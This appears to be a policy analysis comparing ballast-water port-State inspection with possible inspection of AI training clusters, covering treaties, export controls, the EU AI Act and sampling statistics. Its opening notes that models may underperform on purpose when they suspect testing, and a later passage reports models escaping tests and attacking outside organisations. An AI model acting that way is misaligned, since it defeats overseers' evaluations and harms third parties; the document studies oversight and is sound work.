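Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of conduct to a model that suspects it is being tested. Such a model might underperform on purpose, but testers who can retrain it may be able to bring out the ability by rewarding success on similar tasks. The same method does not work for conduct, because training a model to behave well in a test does not reveal how it would have behaved unobserved. A government that approved models before release could therefore put somewhat more trust in a finding about what a model can do than in one about what it will do.

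## Who has the right to inspect

A discharge limit or a compute threshold does little unless someone has the right to check whether the carrier complies. Premise 2 is that the carrier comes under the authority of a state that has reason to check. This fits a ship in a foreign port well, but a training cluster never enters a foreign port, so a state that wants to check another country's clusters needs another source of leverage.

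### Why a port State may board a foreign ship

On the high seas, the flag State has almost exclusive authority over a merchant ship, and other countries' officers may board it only in a few cases, such as suspected piracy. In port, the ship is on the port State's territory and subject to its law. Foreign merchant ships have no general right to enter a port except in distress, so the port State may set conditions on entry, and an owner who sends a ship there accepts them.

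The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the 1982 treaty on states' general rights at sea, builds on this principle. Article 25 lets a coastal state take the necessary steps to stop a ship bound for its ports from breaching the conditions of entry. Under Article 211, a state that sets such conditions to prevent pollution must publish them and notify the IMO, so shipowners can learn the terms before a voyage.

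Article 218 of UNCLOS lets a port State act on some discharges outside its own waters. If a ship now in port broke international rules by discharging on the high seas, the port State may investigate and bring proceedings. For a discharge in another country's waters, it needs a request from that country, from the flag State or from a country that the discharge damaged or threatened, unless its own waters are also at risk. It is debatable whether the article covers living organisms, because UNCLOS defines pollution as the introduction of "substances or energy" and deals with alien species separately, in Article 196. The uncertainty seldom matters for ballast, because ships normally discharge it in the port where they load, and the port State has full authority there.

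The Ballast Water Management Convention gives port States specific powers, according to the text from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. A port State may warn, detain or exclude a ship that has broken the rules. If a sample indicates a threat to health or the environment, the port State must forbid the ship to discharge ballast water until the threat is gone. It may also inspect a ship if another Party asks it to and sends sufficient evidence. If it lets an offending ship sail on, it must tell the next port.

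The port State's powers have limits too. It has to accept a valid certificate, although it may still sample the water. If it sets stricter rules, it must check compliance itself and can't ask the flag State for extra surveys. When it finds a violation in its waters, it can prosecute under its own law or send the evidence to the flag State. A flag State that receives such a report must investigate. If it has taken no action within a year, it has to tell the Party that complained, but the article sets no penalty for inaction.

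### Lax flag States

The flag State has some reason to be lenient, because many registries compete for ships. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, most of it for foreign owners who pay them fees. A registry that enforces the rules strictly may lose ships to one that doesn't, while the damage from dirty ballast water falls on coasts elsewhere.

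The port State has the opposite interest, since the mussels would end up in its own water pipes. The shipowner cannot avoid its inspections by changing flags, because a ship that carries grain from Vancouver must go to Vancouver whatever flag it flies. Countries that export bulky goods receive a lot of ballast water. Australia and Canada, which brought the problem to IMO, are both such exporters.

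A port State gains from inspecting when

s × D > c

where D is the damage that inspections prevent on average, s is the share of that damage that would have fallen on the port State, and c is what inspecting costs it, including any trade that moves to other ports. Suppose that inspections cost $1 million a year and prevent $5 million of damage. If 40 per cent of the damage would have been on the port State's own coast, it saves $2 million and comes out ahead. If its share is 15 per cent, it saves only $750,000 and has no selfish reason to inspect, although the region as a whole would still gain.

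Port States have a reason to inspect, but it is often weaker than the total damage would justify. An invasive species that arrives in one harbour can spread to neighbouring ones, and a port that delays ships may lose them to a rival along the coast. Fourteen European maritime authorities dealt with the second problem in 1982 by signing the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which they coordinate inspections and share the results. The ballast treaty also encourages regional agreements, particularly around enclosed and semi-enclosed seas.

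### Ships of countries outside the treaty

A treaty cannot bind a country that has not agreed to it, so Article 3.3 places the duty on the Parties. They must apply the Convention's requirements to ships from non-Party countries as far as necessary to ensure that those ships receive "no more favourable treatment". The United States has never joined, but an American tanker that discharges ballast in Rotterdam must still meet the Convention's standards because the Netherlands, a Party, has made them a condition of using its ports.

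Without this rule, an owner could avoid the cost of treatment by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty, and each new Party would put its own fleet at a disadvantage. The rule limits that saving to routes between such countries. Inspectors may even examine a non-Party's ship more closely because it can't hold the Convention's certificate, so owners carry other documents to show that their ships comply.

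The rule would be attractive for AI, where a treaty might well begin without the United States or China. A Party could hold foreign developers to the same requirements as its own whenever they built a cluster in its territory or sold a model to its citizens. It could not apply those requirements to a foreign developer that trained a model at home and kept it there.

### Warships and government AI

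Article 3.2(e) exempts warships, naval auxiliaries and other state-owned or state-operated ships "used, for the time being, only on government non-commercial service". Their own governments must ensure that they act consistently with the Convention, so far as this is reasonable and doesn't impair their operations. Foreign officers may not inspect them. The exemption probably weakens environmental protection only slightly, since merchant ships carry most of the world's ballast.

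Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) make a similar exception in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposes a global AI regime. For practical reasons, they exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Private companies do most of the advanced development, and Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear there first. They think military arms control is desirable but will come slowly, and that civilian rules could serve as a testing ground for it.

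The same exemption would leave a larger gap in an AI treaty. Warships are easy to recognize and remain warships for decades, but a cluster can train a commercial chatbot one month and a military model the next on the same chips, and the weights of a general model can serve both purposes. Article 3.2(e) bases exemption on a ship's present use. Under similar wording, a government could shield a training run from inspection by operating the cluster while the run lasted. A treaty might instead exempt named sites with a declared number of chips, but rivals would still have to trust that number without inspecting the sites they would most want to see.

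### A carrier that stays at home

The Convention exempts a Party's ships that operate only in that Party's own waters, unless the Party decides that their discharges would cause damage there or in other States. For a floating platform that drills for oil, the coastal State takes the place of the flag State. A training cluster is more like this platform than a cargo ship, because the government with authority over the site would also certify it.

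In the simplest version of the AI argument, the host State corresponds to the port State. It has the necessary legal powers, since it can send officials into a data centre under its own law. But its interests are closer to a flag State's. It gains investment, tax revenue and perhaps an advantage over its rivals, and a developer that finds its rules too strict can build the next cluster elsewhere. Moving a cluster is much harder than changing a ship's registration, but developers can also rent computing abroad instead.

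The inequality for port States applies here too, with c now including lost investment and any lead conceded to a rival. If a model's harms would fall mostly on other countries, s is small and the host State has little reason to inspect. But if those harms could be catastrophic, D may be so large that even a small share of it outweighs c. A government that takes such risks seriously therefore has a selfish reason to inspect its own developers, unless it believes a rival will build the same model anyway, because its inspections would then prevent much less damage.

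The United States has shown that a host State can act when it sees a danger. In 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration cleared a broad launch that July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a more forceful intervention, in which the White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid breaking the order. Neither intervention gave another government a way to check the models, and the order to Anthropic was meant to keep foreigners out.

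### What American officials could inspect

Under a US executive order, companies can choose to offer the government their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* contrasts this with Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, which would make federal access mandatory but would not require companies to get approval before release or to fix problems found in testing.

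Three further proposals from late 2026 go beyond access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
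| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use as well as release, possible limits on growth in capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act's use of outside verifiers resembles shipping, where many flag States leave surveys to private classification societies paid by the shipowners. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, register developers and receive reports of critical safety incidents, including any unauthorised access to model weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, adds that developers would have 72 hours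 to report an incident and that the largest would have to disclose who owns them. The GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry they audit.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to an inspection of training itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to development. Compute is one of those inputs, so officials would need a way to find out how much a company was using. The tests before internal use also matter, because a company can use a powerful model for its own research without selling it.

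The AI safety bill outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) is still a draft. Its one Republican and two Democratic sponsors were seeking comments on the text in November. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

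All of these inspectors would report to the US government or be licensed by it, and none of the published descriptions mentions foreign inspectors. A foreign government could rely on the results only as far as it trusted the United States to test its own companies honestly and share the findings. Under the Ballast Water Management Convention, a port State that doubts another government's certificate can at least sample the ship's ballast water.

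### Chips as a point of control

Most countries that want a large training cluster have to import the chips. Trager and colleagues note that the supply chain is highly concentrated, and a few companies in a few countries control the hardest steps. An exporting country could therefore make inspection a condition of sale, much as a port makes it a condition of entry. American export officials already visit some foreign buyers to check that controlled goods are where they should be. These visits need the host government's cooperation, but the United States can restrict sales to buyers it cannot check.

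This leverage is strongest before delivery. Once a cluster is running, the exporter can still withhold replacement parts, software updates and newer chips that train models faster, but an owner with a stock of spares could keep the cluster running for years. A port State keeps its leverage because the ship has to return to port for every cargo. Chips that reported their location or use would make the exporter's leverage last longer, if owners could not disable the reporting.

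Chips can also reach buyers who never agreed to any conditions. In December 2026, committees in both houses of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. If lawmakers have to ask a manufacturer where its products went, an inspection regime that starts from sales records will miss some clusters.

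Exporters also have a commercial interest in leniency. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports that the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. In January 2026 the administration relaxed its licensing policy for advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200, and some members of Congress responded with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress oversight of these exports. A government that wants the sales may not insist on conditions that deter buyers, so exporting chips can create the same conflict of interest as registering ships.

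An even greater weakness is that the leverage is mostly one-sided. Nearly every maritime country is both a flag State and a port State, so it accepts inspections of its ships abroad and inspects foreign ships at home. With chips, the United States is both a leading supplier and a leading host of training clusters. It could impose conditions on a cluster in the Gulf, but the Gulf state couldn't do the same to one in Texas. Taiwan and the Netherlands control parts of the supply chain, but they depend on the United States for their security. China has been developing its own chips, and tighter foreign conditions give it more reason to do so. Conditions on chip exports could thus support inspections in many third countries while leaving the two most important countries, the United States and China, largely unchecked.

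### Access to a market

A jurisdiction with a large market can also set conditions for entering it. The EU's AI Act applies to developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they trained them, so its effect is similar to that of the Convention's rule of no more favourable treatment. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request documents from a developer, evaluate its model, restrict the model's sale and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

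Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission's evaluators may seek access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Act's provisions on these evaluations do not entitle them to enter a data centre in another country, which would require that country's consent. A regulator that controls market access can therefore examine what a developer sells, but gets only indirect evidence of how much computing went into it.

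The Commission soon used its powers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, says the office acted after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

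According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), by December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had also asked whether the breaches affected any EU-based organisation. If they did, the EU would be quite close to a port State, because it would be a victim with authority over something the companies want.

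It is disputed whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Both breaches happened during tests, and Constantin (2026) noted in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have questioned whether the rules apply to such tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A test can also have real effects without being the kind of real-world test the drafters had in mind, which was a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

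This dispute matters a great deal for premise 2, because training happens before a model goes on sale. If the exemption is broad, the EU can examine a model only once it reaches the market, and a developer can avoid examination by keeping the model in-house. If the exemption is narrow, a company that sells any model in Europe might have to answer for risky work on its other models. The narrow reading would make market access a much better substitute for a port, but it would also invite complaints that the EU was regulating laboratories in California.

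Even then, the EU could check only companies that want European customers, which excludes military laboratories and developers that serve only their home market. Someone who publishes weights on the open internet can reach European users without permission. Small countries would have trouble copying the approach because a company could leave. Ships are less likely to avoid a small port State, at least when its port is the only convenient outlet for a cargo.

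### Goods made with AI

The proposal from Trager and colleagues would place conditions on market access for ordinary trade as well as AI services. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, leaving national regulators to deal with individual companies. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

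The design draws on IMO and two other bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. In each case an international organisation sets standards for states, and other states or companies press them to comply. A state's certification could depend on whether it enforces the import bans. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem of collective action, because members would have to coordinate to stop enforcing the rules. A poor country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, so that it would not need to build its own expertise.

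The scheme directly addresses the problem of lax host States, because a lenient government would put its whole export industry at risk. It might also cover models that are never sold. If a company used an in-house model to design a drug and then exported the drug, the import ban would apply in principle.

The ban would be hard to enforce. An inspector can find organisms in a sample of ballast water, but a customs officer can't tell by examining a drug or a car part whether an AI model helped to design it, let alone where that model was trained. Officials would have to rely on suppliers' declarations. Because AI is used across so much of the economy, a strict ban could cover most of what an uncertified country sells, while a narrow one would give that country little reason to change its policy.

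Trade law raises a second difficulty, and Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to it. The closest precedent is a 1998 ruling by the World Trade Organization's appeals body on an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their fleets to protect turtles. The appeals body accepted that such a measure could qualify for an environmental exception, but ruled against the United States because it had applied the ban in a discriminatory way. An AI ban might therefore survive if the countries imposing it applied it even-handedly and allowed for different ways of meeting the standard.

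The political obstacles may be greater than the legal ones. Few governments could do without a large share of American or Chinese goods, and both countries could retaliate. A threat of exclusion works best on states that need the members' markets more than the members need theirs. That is true of most states, but not of the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. The scheme also depends on agreement about minimum standards, which Trager and colleagues treat as a precondition.

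### Inspectors by consent

Nuclear safeguards depend instead on the host state's consent. Uranium enrichment plants and reactors, like AI training clusters, stay in one place, so foreign inspectors can see them only if the host state lets them in. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify their nuclear material. Each state declares what material it has and where. Inspectors check these declarations against measurements and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. Many states have also accepted a later protocol that gives the agency access to more places at short notice.

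An inspection agreement would suit training clusters better than port State control does, because inspectors would not have to wait for a chip, a model or a product to cross a border. Each State would declare its large clusters, and inspectors would visit those sites and investigate signs of undeclared ones. The agreement would combine the host State's authority with inspectors from countries that have reason to be suspicious, as premise 2 requires.

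Critics worry most about secrets. An inspector might learn from an AI developer how to build a better model, and Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring body for this purpose. They prefer to have domestic regulators deal with the companies, partly to ease that fear and partly because local regulators can respond faster. But outsiders must then trust the regulator. The more an inspector could establish without seeing code, data or weights, the less serious this trade-off would be.

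A state can also withdraw its consent to inspection, as North Korea did when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced within weeks that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot impose penalties itself. Port State control is less vulnerable to withdrawal, because port States' authority comes from jurisdiction over their own ports. They could keep inspecting a flag State's ships even if it left the ballast treaty.

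The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from mandatory safeguards, although all five have voluntarily accepted safeguards at some civilian sites. An AI treaty with a similar exemption might exclude the United States and China, which would defeat much of its purpose.

A port call regularly gives one state both authority over a ship and a reason to inspect it, but AI clusters have no equivalent. A state can have authority over a cluster because the cluster is on its territory, or a reason to inspect it because the harm might reach that state. Access to chips and markets is better suited to persuading states to accept inspections than to imposing inspections without their consent. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members are exporting countries, has used trade this way since 1992, when it made comprehensive safeguards a general condition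 of supplying nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons. Chip exporters could similarly make inspections a condition of supply, and many countries would probably accept.

The United States and China are less open to such pressure, so each would have to admit the other's inspectors in exchange for access of its own. The United States and the Soviet Union made such a bargain in the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, American inspectors could watch the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in the Urals, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

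## How inspectors check a ship's ballast water

Premise 3 is that an inspector can learn enough from a quick check of the carrier without taking the owner's secrets. Secrecy is barely an issue with ballast, because a competitor would gain little from a ship's record book or a sample of its ballast water, and the maker of a treatment system has already shown its design to the government that approved it. Time is the main constraint, since every hour in port costs the ship's owner money, so officers mostly read documents, question the crew and look at the equipment.

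### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a bulk carrier flying Panama's flag arrives at an Australian port to load iron ore, with 30,000 cubic metres of ballast water to discharge. Under Article 9 of the Convention, as published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Australian officer may begin by checking the ship's certificate, reading its record book and sampling the water. The officer must accept a valid certificate.

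The officer can compare the record book with records that are harder to alter, such as the ship's past positions, its cargo papers and the data that newer treatment systems store automatically. An entry must be wrong if it shows the crew treating 8,000 cubic metres in four hours with equipment rated at 1,000 cubic metres an hour.

Some wrong entries are honest mistakes. In 2026, Australia and several co-sponsors asked IMO to define "final total quantity", a term in its record-keeping guidance, to end inconsistent recording and reduce confusion during inspections (IMO, *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session*, 2026).

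The officer may carry out a detailed inspection only if the ship has no valid certificate or there are "clear grounds" for suspicion. The officer has clear grounds if there is good reason to believe that the ship or its equipment does not substantially match the certificate, or that the master or crew do not know the essential ballast procedures or have not followed them. A missing filter or an engineer who can't start the treatment system when asked would probably be enough. The officer might then run the system, test its sensors and alarms, and compare its stored data with the record book.

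At this point, Article 9 also requires the port State to make sure the ship does not discharge ballast until it can do so without threatening harm. The bulk carrier can't take on a full cargo of ore with 30,000 cubic metres of water still aboard, so a ban on discharge largely stops it from loading. The master therefore has a strong reason to get the system working, whether or not there is a fine.

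If the officer finds a violation, Australia can warn, detain or exclude the ship under Article 10. It can also let the ship leave to discharge elsewhere or go to a repair yard or a reception facility on land, provided this creates no threat. Under Article 11, Australia must notify the ship and send Panama a report with the evidence. If Australia has detained the ship or stopped the discharge, the officer must also write to Panama's authorities at once and inform the organisation that issued the certificate. If the ship sails on with the matter unresolved, Australia must tell the next port.

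### Who pays for delay

Inspectors must not unduly delay a ship to analyse a sample. Article 12 requires governments to make all possible efforts to avoid undue delay during inspections in general, and it grants compensation for any loss or damage such a delay causes.

The Convention does not define "undue". Inspectors can presumably hold a ship while its crew repair a broken treatment system, but probably can't hold one with sound papers for two days while a laboratory cultures bacteria. Gard's *Ballast water management on the PSC agenda* (2025), a briefing from a marine insurer, describes cases in which Australian officers asked for more information and concluded that the crew had not managed the ballast. Cargo work on those ships started one to three days late. An owner would have trouble calling that delay undue, because the officers' suspicion proved correct.

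The rule still gives an officer who wants to avoid trouble a reason to let doubtful ships go. If a ship costs $20,000 a day to hire, a mistaken three-day delay could cost the port State $60,000 or more. If the officer instead lets a ship discharge live mussel larvae, nobody will notice for years, and even then nobody is likely to trace the invasion to that ship. The European Union has reduced the financial risk for its own ports by requiring owners who claim that a delay was undue to prove it.

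### How ports share records and choose ships

No port has enough officers to inspect every ship, and a ship that passed in Rotterdam on Monday doesn't need another full inspection in Hamburg on Thursday. The 27 authorities in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) enter their inspection results in THETIS, a shared database that the European Maritime Safety Agency runs. The public can also use it to look up individual ships.

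One similar agreement, the Tokyo MOU, began work in 1994 and has 22 members around the Asia-Pacific, including Australia, China, Japan and Russia. Its database centre is in Moscow, under Russia's transport ministry, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Preliminary Results of the CIC on Ballast Water Management, 2004* (2026). The Paris members suspended Russia in May 2022, so political rivals can evidently keep sharing inspection records in one region after they have stopped in another.

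Paris MoU officers carried out 16,474 inspections of all kinds in 2025. They found faults in 9,879, detained ships in 688 and banned 19 ships from the region's ports, according to the Paris MoU's annual report for that year. Of the 45 bans in the three years to 2025, 33 were for repeated detentions and 11 were for failing to go to an agreed repair yard.

Officers choose which ships to inspect by risk. A ship's risk profile depends on its type, age and record, and on the records of its flag State, its manager and the organisation that certified it. Officers typically inspect high-risk ships about every six months, while low-risk ships may go two or three years without an inspection. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag State has undergone an IMO audit and is on the Paris MoU's White List.

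The lists rest on a simple statistical test. The Paris MoU treats a 7 per cent detention rate as the yardstick and allows for luck. For a flag State with N inspections over three years,

Black List: detentions above 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

White List: detentions below 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

Flag States that fall between the two limits go on a Grey List. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives limits of 433 and 369. Officers detained them 338 times, so Panama is on the White List. Cameroon's ships had 138 inspections and 44 detentions, against an upper limit of 15, so Cameroon is on the Black List. The square-root term makes the grey zone wider, relative to the number of inspections, for flag States with few inspections, so two or three unlucky inspections do not put a small registry on the Black List.

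This system directs officers towards the worst ships in general, but much of the evidence it uses is unrelated to ballast water. Fire safety accounted for 17 per cent of the faults officers recorded in 2025, and ballast water for about 3 per cent. The crew of a well-run ship probably maintains both its fire doors and its ballast filters, but the link between the two may be weak. The Paris MoU plans to add environmental measures to the risk profile in July 2027.

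Selecting ships by risk also fails when a ship avoids the region's ports. Paris MoU (2026) acknowledged this limit after its committee met in May, and reported a growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. Forged certificates are a particular problem because, under the treaty, officers must accept valid ones, so the committee has asked for practical guidance on suspect ships.

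### Who issues the certificate

Few flag States have surveyors in every port, so most rely on classification societies, which also set technical standards for ships. IMO calls a society acting for a flag State a recognised organisation. The shipowner generally chooses one from the flag State's approved list, pays its fees and can switch to another.

A society that refuses certificates too often risks losing customers to a more lenient one. Auditors and credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest. The usual reply is that a society's approval has value only if others trust it. Insurers, banks and cargo owners want a certificate from a reputable society, and a shipowner who moves to a lax one may pay more for insurance or lose business. Flag States can also withdraw a society's authority.

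Port State control adds an outside check, because the officer works for neither the owner nor the society. The Paris MoU ranks societies by detentions in which the officer held the society responsible for a fault. In 2025 such detentions followed 0.43 per cent of inspections on average. DNV, a large Norwegian society, had eight in 6,078 inspections, or 0.13 per cent. A catch-all group of small organisations had 11 in 95, or nearly 12 per cent.

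That difference suggests that payment by shipowners does not make the major societies unreliable, but leaves room for much worse ones at the bottom of the market. The figures are less reassuring about ballast water, because they cover every kind of certificate and include only faults that an officer noticed and blamed on the society. If a surveyor approves a treatment system that runs properly but leaves too many organisms alive, an officer who only watches it run will not notice the problem either. The annual report also finds a measurable decline in the quality of some societies, although the decline has not yet changed their rankings.

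### Two ways to test the water

Only a sample shows directly whether a discharge meets D-2. Under IMO's guidelines for port State control, adopted in 2014, sampling comes after the initial and more detailed inspections, although the Convention allows an officer to sample at the outset. The guidelines describe two kinds of sample analysis, a quick indicative one and a slower detailed one.

For an indicative analysis, the officer draws water from the discharge pipe and measures something that living organisms produce. One method uses an enzyme that gives off light when it meets ATP, a molecule that supplies energy in living cells. Another measures the fluorescence of chlorophyll in live algae when light shines on the sample. The officer can get a result while the ship is still in port, sometimes within minutes. But the tester has to convert the amount of light into an estimated number of organisms,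 and a chlorophyll test can't detect animals such as mussel larvae, so indicative analysis is mainly useful for finding gross failures.

In a detailed analysis, the team counts the organisms. For the larger size class, it passes at least a cubic metre of water through a fine net and examines what the net collects under a microscope. Specialists identify the living organisms by watching for movement or adding a stain that glows in living cells. They have to work fast because organisms die in the sample. To count the bacteria, a laboratory grows colonies, which takes a day or more.

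A detailed result may arrive after the ship has discharged its ballast water and sailed. The result can still support a prosecution or warn the next port, but it is too late to keep the organisms in that water out of the harbour.

### What a count can prove

Even a perfect count is uncertain, because the number of organisms in a cubic metre varies by chance from one part of the discharge to another. If they drift independently and the true density is d per cubic metre, a sample of V cubic metres contains dV of them on average. The chance of finding exactly k follows the Poisson distribution:

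P(k) = e^(−dV) × (dV)^k / k!

D-2 allows fewer than ten larger organisms per cubic metre, so a one-cubic-metre sample passes if it contains nine or fewer. If the true density is 12 per cubic metre, a fifth over the limit, the chance of counting nine or fewer and passing the ship is about 24 per cent. At 20 per cubic metre, twice the limit, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent.

A compliant ship can also fail by chance. A ship with a true density of nine organisms per cubic metre complies, but a one-cubic-metre sample from it will contain ten or more about 41 per cent of the time. A port State that must pay for undue delays might therefore act only on higher counts. To keep the chance of failing a ship whose density is exactly ten to no more than 5 per cent, it has to pass every sample with 15 or fewer organisms. The table shows how often a ship would pass under each rule.

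| True density per cubic metre | Passes if count is 9 or fewer | Passes if count is 15 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | almost always |
| 9 | 59% | 98% |
| 12 | 24% | 84% |
| 15 | 7% | 57% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 16% |

Under the cautious rule, nearly all compliant ships pass, but so do about one in six of those at double the limit. Larger samples reduce both kinds of error. With the simple rule, the chance of passing a ship at 12 organisms per cubic metre falls from 24 per cent with a one-cubic-metre sample to about 14 per cent with three cubic metres and about 3 per cent with ten. But a ten-cubic-metre sample weighs about ten tonnes, and someone has to filter all of it while the ship discharges.

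Sample size is much less of a problem for the smaller size class, whose limit is ten organisms per millilitre. At that limit, a test tube holding ten millilitres of water contains 100 organisms, whereas collecting 100 of the larger organisms at their limit takes ten cubic metres.

Real samples are less reliable than these figures imply. Plankton clump together, and water from different tanks may have come from different harbours, so counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. A one-cubic-metre sample is also a tiny part of a 30,000-cubic-metre discharge. A quick test is still enough when a treatment system has failed completely and each cubic metre contains thousands of organisms. Sampling is least reliable when the count is just above the limit, which is also where a port State would find it hardest to justify a delay.

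### The inspection campaign of 2025

From September to November 2025, the Paris and Tokyo memoranda ran a joint campaign on ballast water, and several other regions took part. Officers inspected each ship once, using the same ten-question form. *Joint Concentrated Inspection Campaign on Ballast Water Management* (Paris MoU and Tokyo MOU, 2025) published the form a month in advance. *Ballast Water Compliance Faces Global Stress Test*, an article by the marine consultancy Brookes Bell, describes the campaign as the first coordinated effort of its kind since the Convention came into force. The timing made sense because D-2 had applied to all ships only since September 2024.

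The form covers the certificate, the ship's ballast management plan, the crew's knowledge of their duties, the approval and working order of the treatment system, the handling of sediment, and any exemptions. A "no" on any of these points could lead to detention. Two other questions cover whether the crew followed the plan and kept the record book properly, but a "no" on either is not marked as grounds for detention. None of the ten questions requires a water sample.

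In the Asia-Pacific, officers used the form in 6,930 of 9,244 inspections and detained 30 ships over ballast faults. Med MoU (2026), the equivalent body for the Mediterranean, reported 20 such detentions from 1,213 inspections with the form. Abuja MoU's *Report of the Concentrated Inspection Campaign*, which covers West and Central African ports, lists two detentions from 603 such inspections.

| Region | Inspections with the form | Detentions over ballast faults | Detention rate |
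|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific (Tokyo MOU) | 6,930 | 30 | 0.43% |
| Mediterranean (Med MoU) | 1,213 | 20 | 1.6% |
| West and Central Africa (Abuja MoU) | 603 | 2 | 0.33% |

The Mediterranean detention rate is nearly four times the Asia-Pacific one. The Mediterranean ships may have been worse, since general cargo ships made up 39 per cent of inspections there and accounted for many of the detentions in both regions. The officers may also have been stricter. The Paris MoU's press release gives no figure for detentions, but RISK4SEA's *PSC CIC on Ballast Water Management (BWM)*, an analysis by a company that sells inspection data, found that the Paris region had about half as many detentions as the leading regions, despite carrying out more than twice as many inspections as the Mediterranean or the Black Sea. An owner's chance of detention may therefore depend partly on where the ship calls.

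Less serious faults were common. The Tokyo MOU recorded about 24 ballast deficiencies for every 100 inspections of ships from each of the three most-inspected flag States, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. Some ships had more than one deficiency, so the share of ships with a fault was probably lower. Treatment systems that did not work were the most common fault and the most common reason for detention. In the Mediterranean, inspectors most often found fault with the record book, marking "no" for it in nearly 8 per cent of inspections.

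The risk profile helped find the worst ships. Of the 30 ships detained in the Asia-Pacific, 26 were classed as high-risk. The flag State was a poorer guide, since most of the detained ships' flag States were on the Tokyo MOU's list of high performers.

The Paris MoU found that most ships had the core documents but that approved plans and certificates "did not always translate to reality". Systems were often out of order and crews did not know some of the procedures. In all of 2025, its officers recorded 1,591 ballast deficiencies, up from 965 in 2024. The campaign probably explains much of the rise, because officers find more faults when their form includes questions about them.

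The campaign is better evidence about equipment and training than about what ships discharged. Owners had a month to prepare, and Gard advised them to use the form as a checklist, so the results may make the fleet look better than it is. The press releases from the Paris, Tokyo and Mediterranean bodies don't include the number of ships that had their water sampled. Australia tested the discharge of 30 ships in its ports in 2025, as part of a research project that it reported to IMO. Its biosecurity officers had carried out 12,987 inspections in the year to November 2024, which suggests that full tests are rare.

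Those Australian inspections had worse results for shipowners than the campaign did. Gard reports that almost 30 per cent involved some failure to comply with the ballast rules. Poor maintenance and crews who did not know the ballast plan accounted for 70 per cent of the reports. In some cases, crews had deliberately changed the settings that trigger a system's alarms. In others, faulty software let a system keep running after it had broken down. An officer who only checks that the system is switched on could easily miss either problem.

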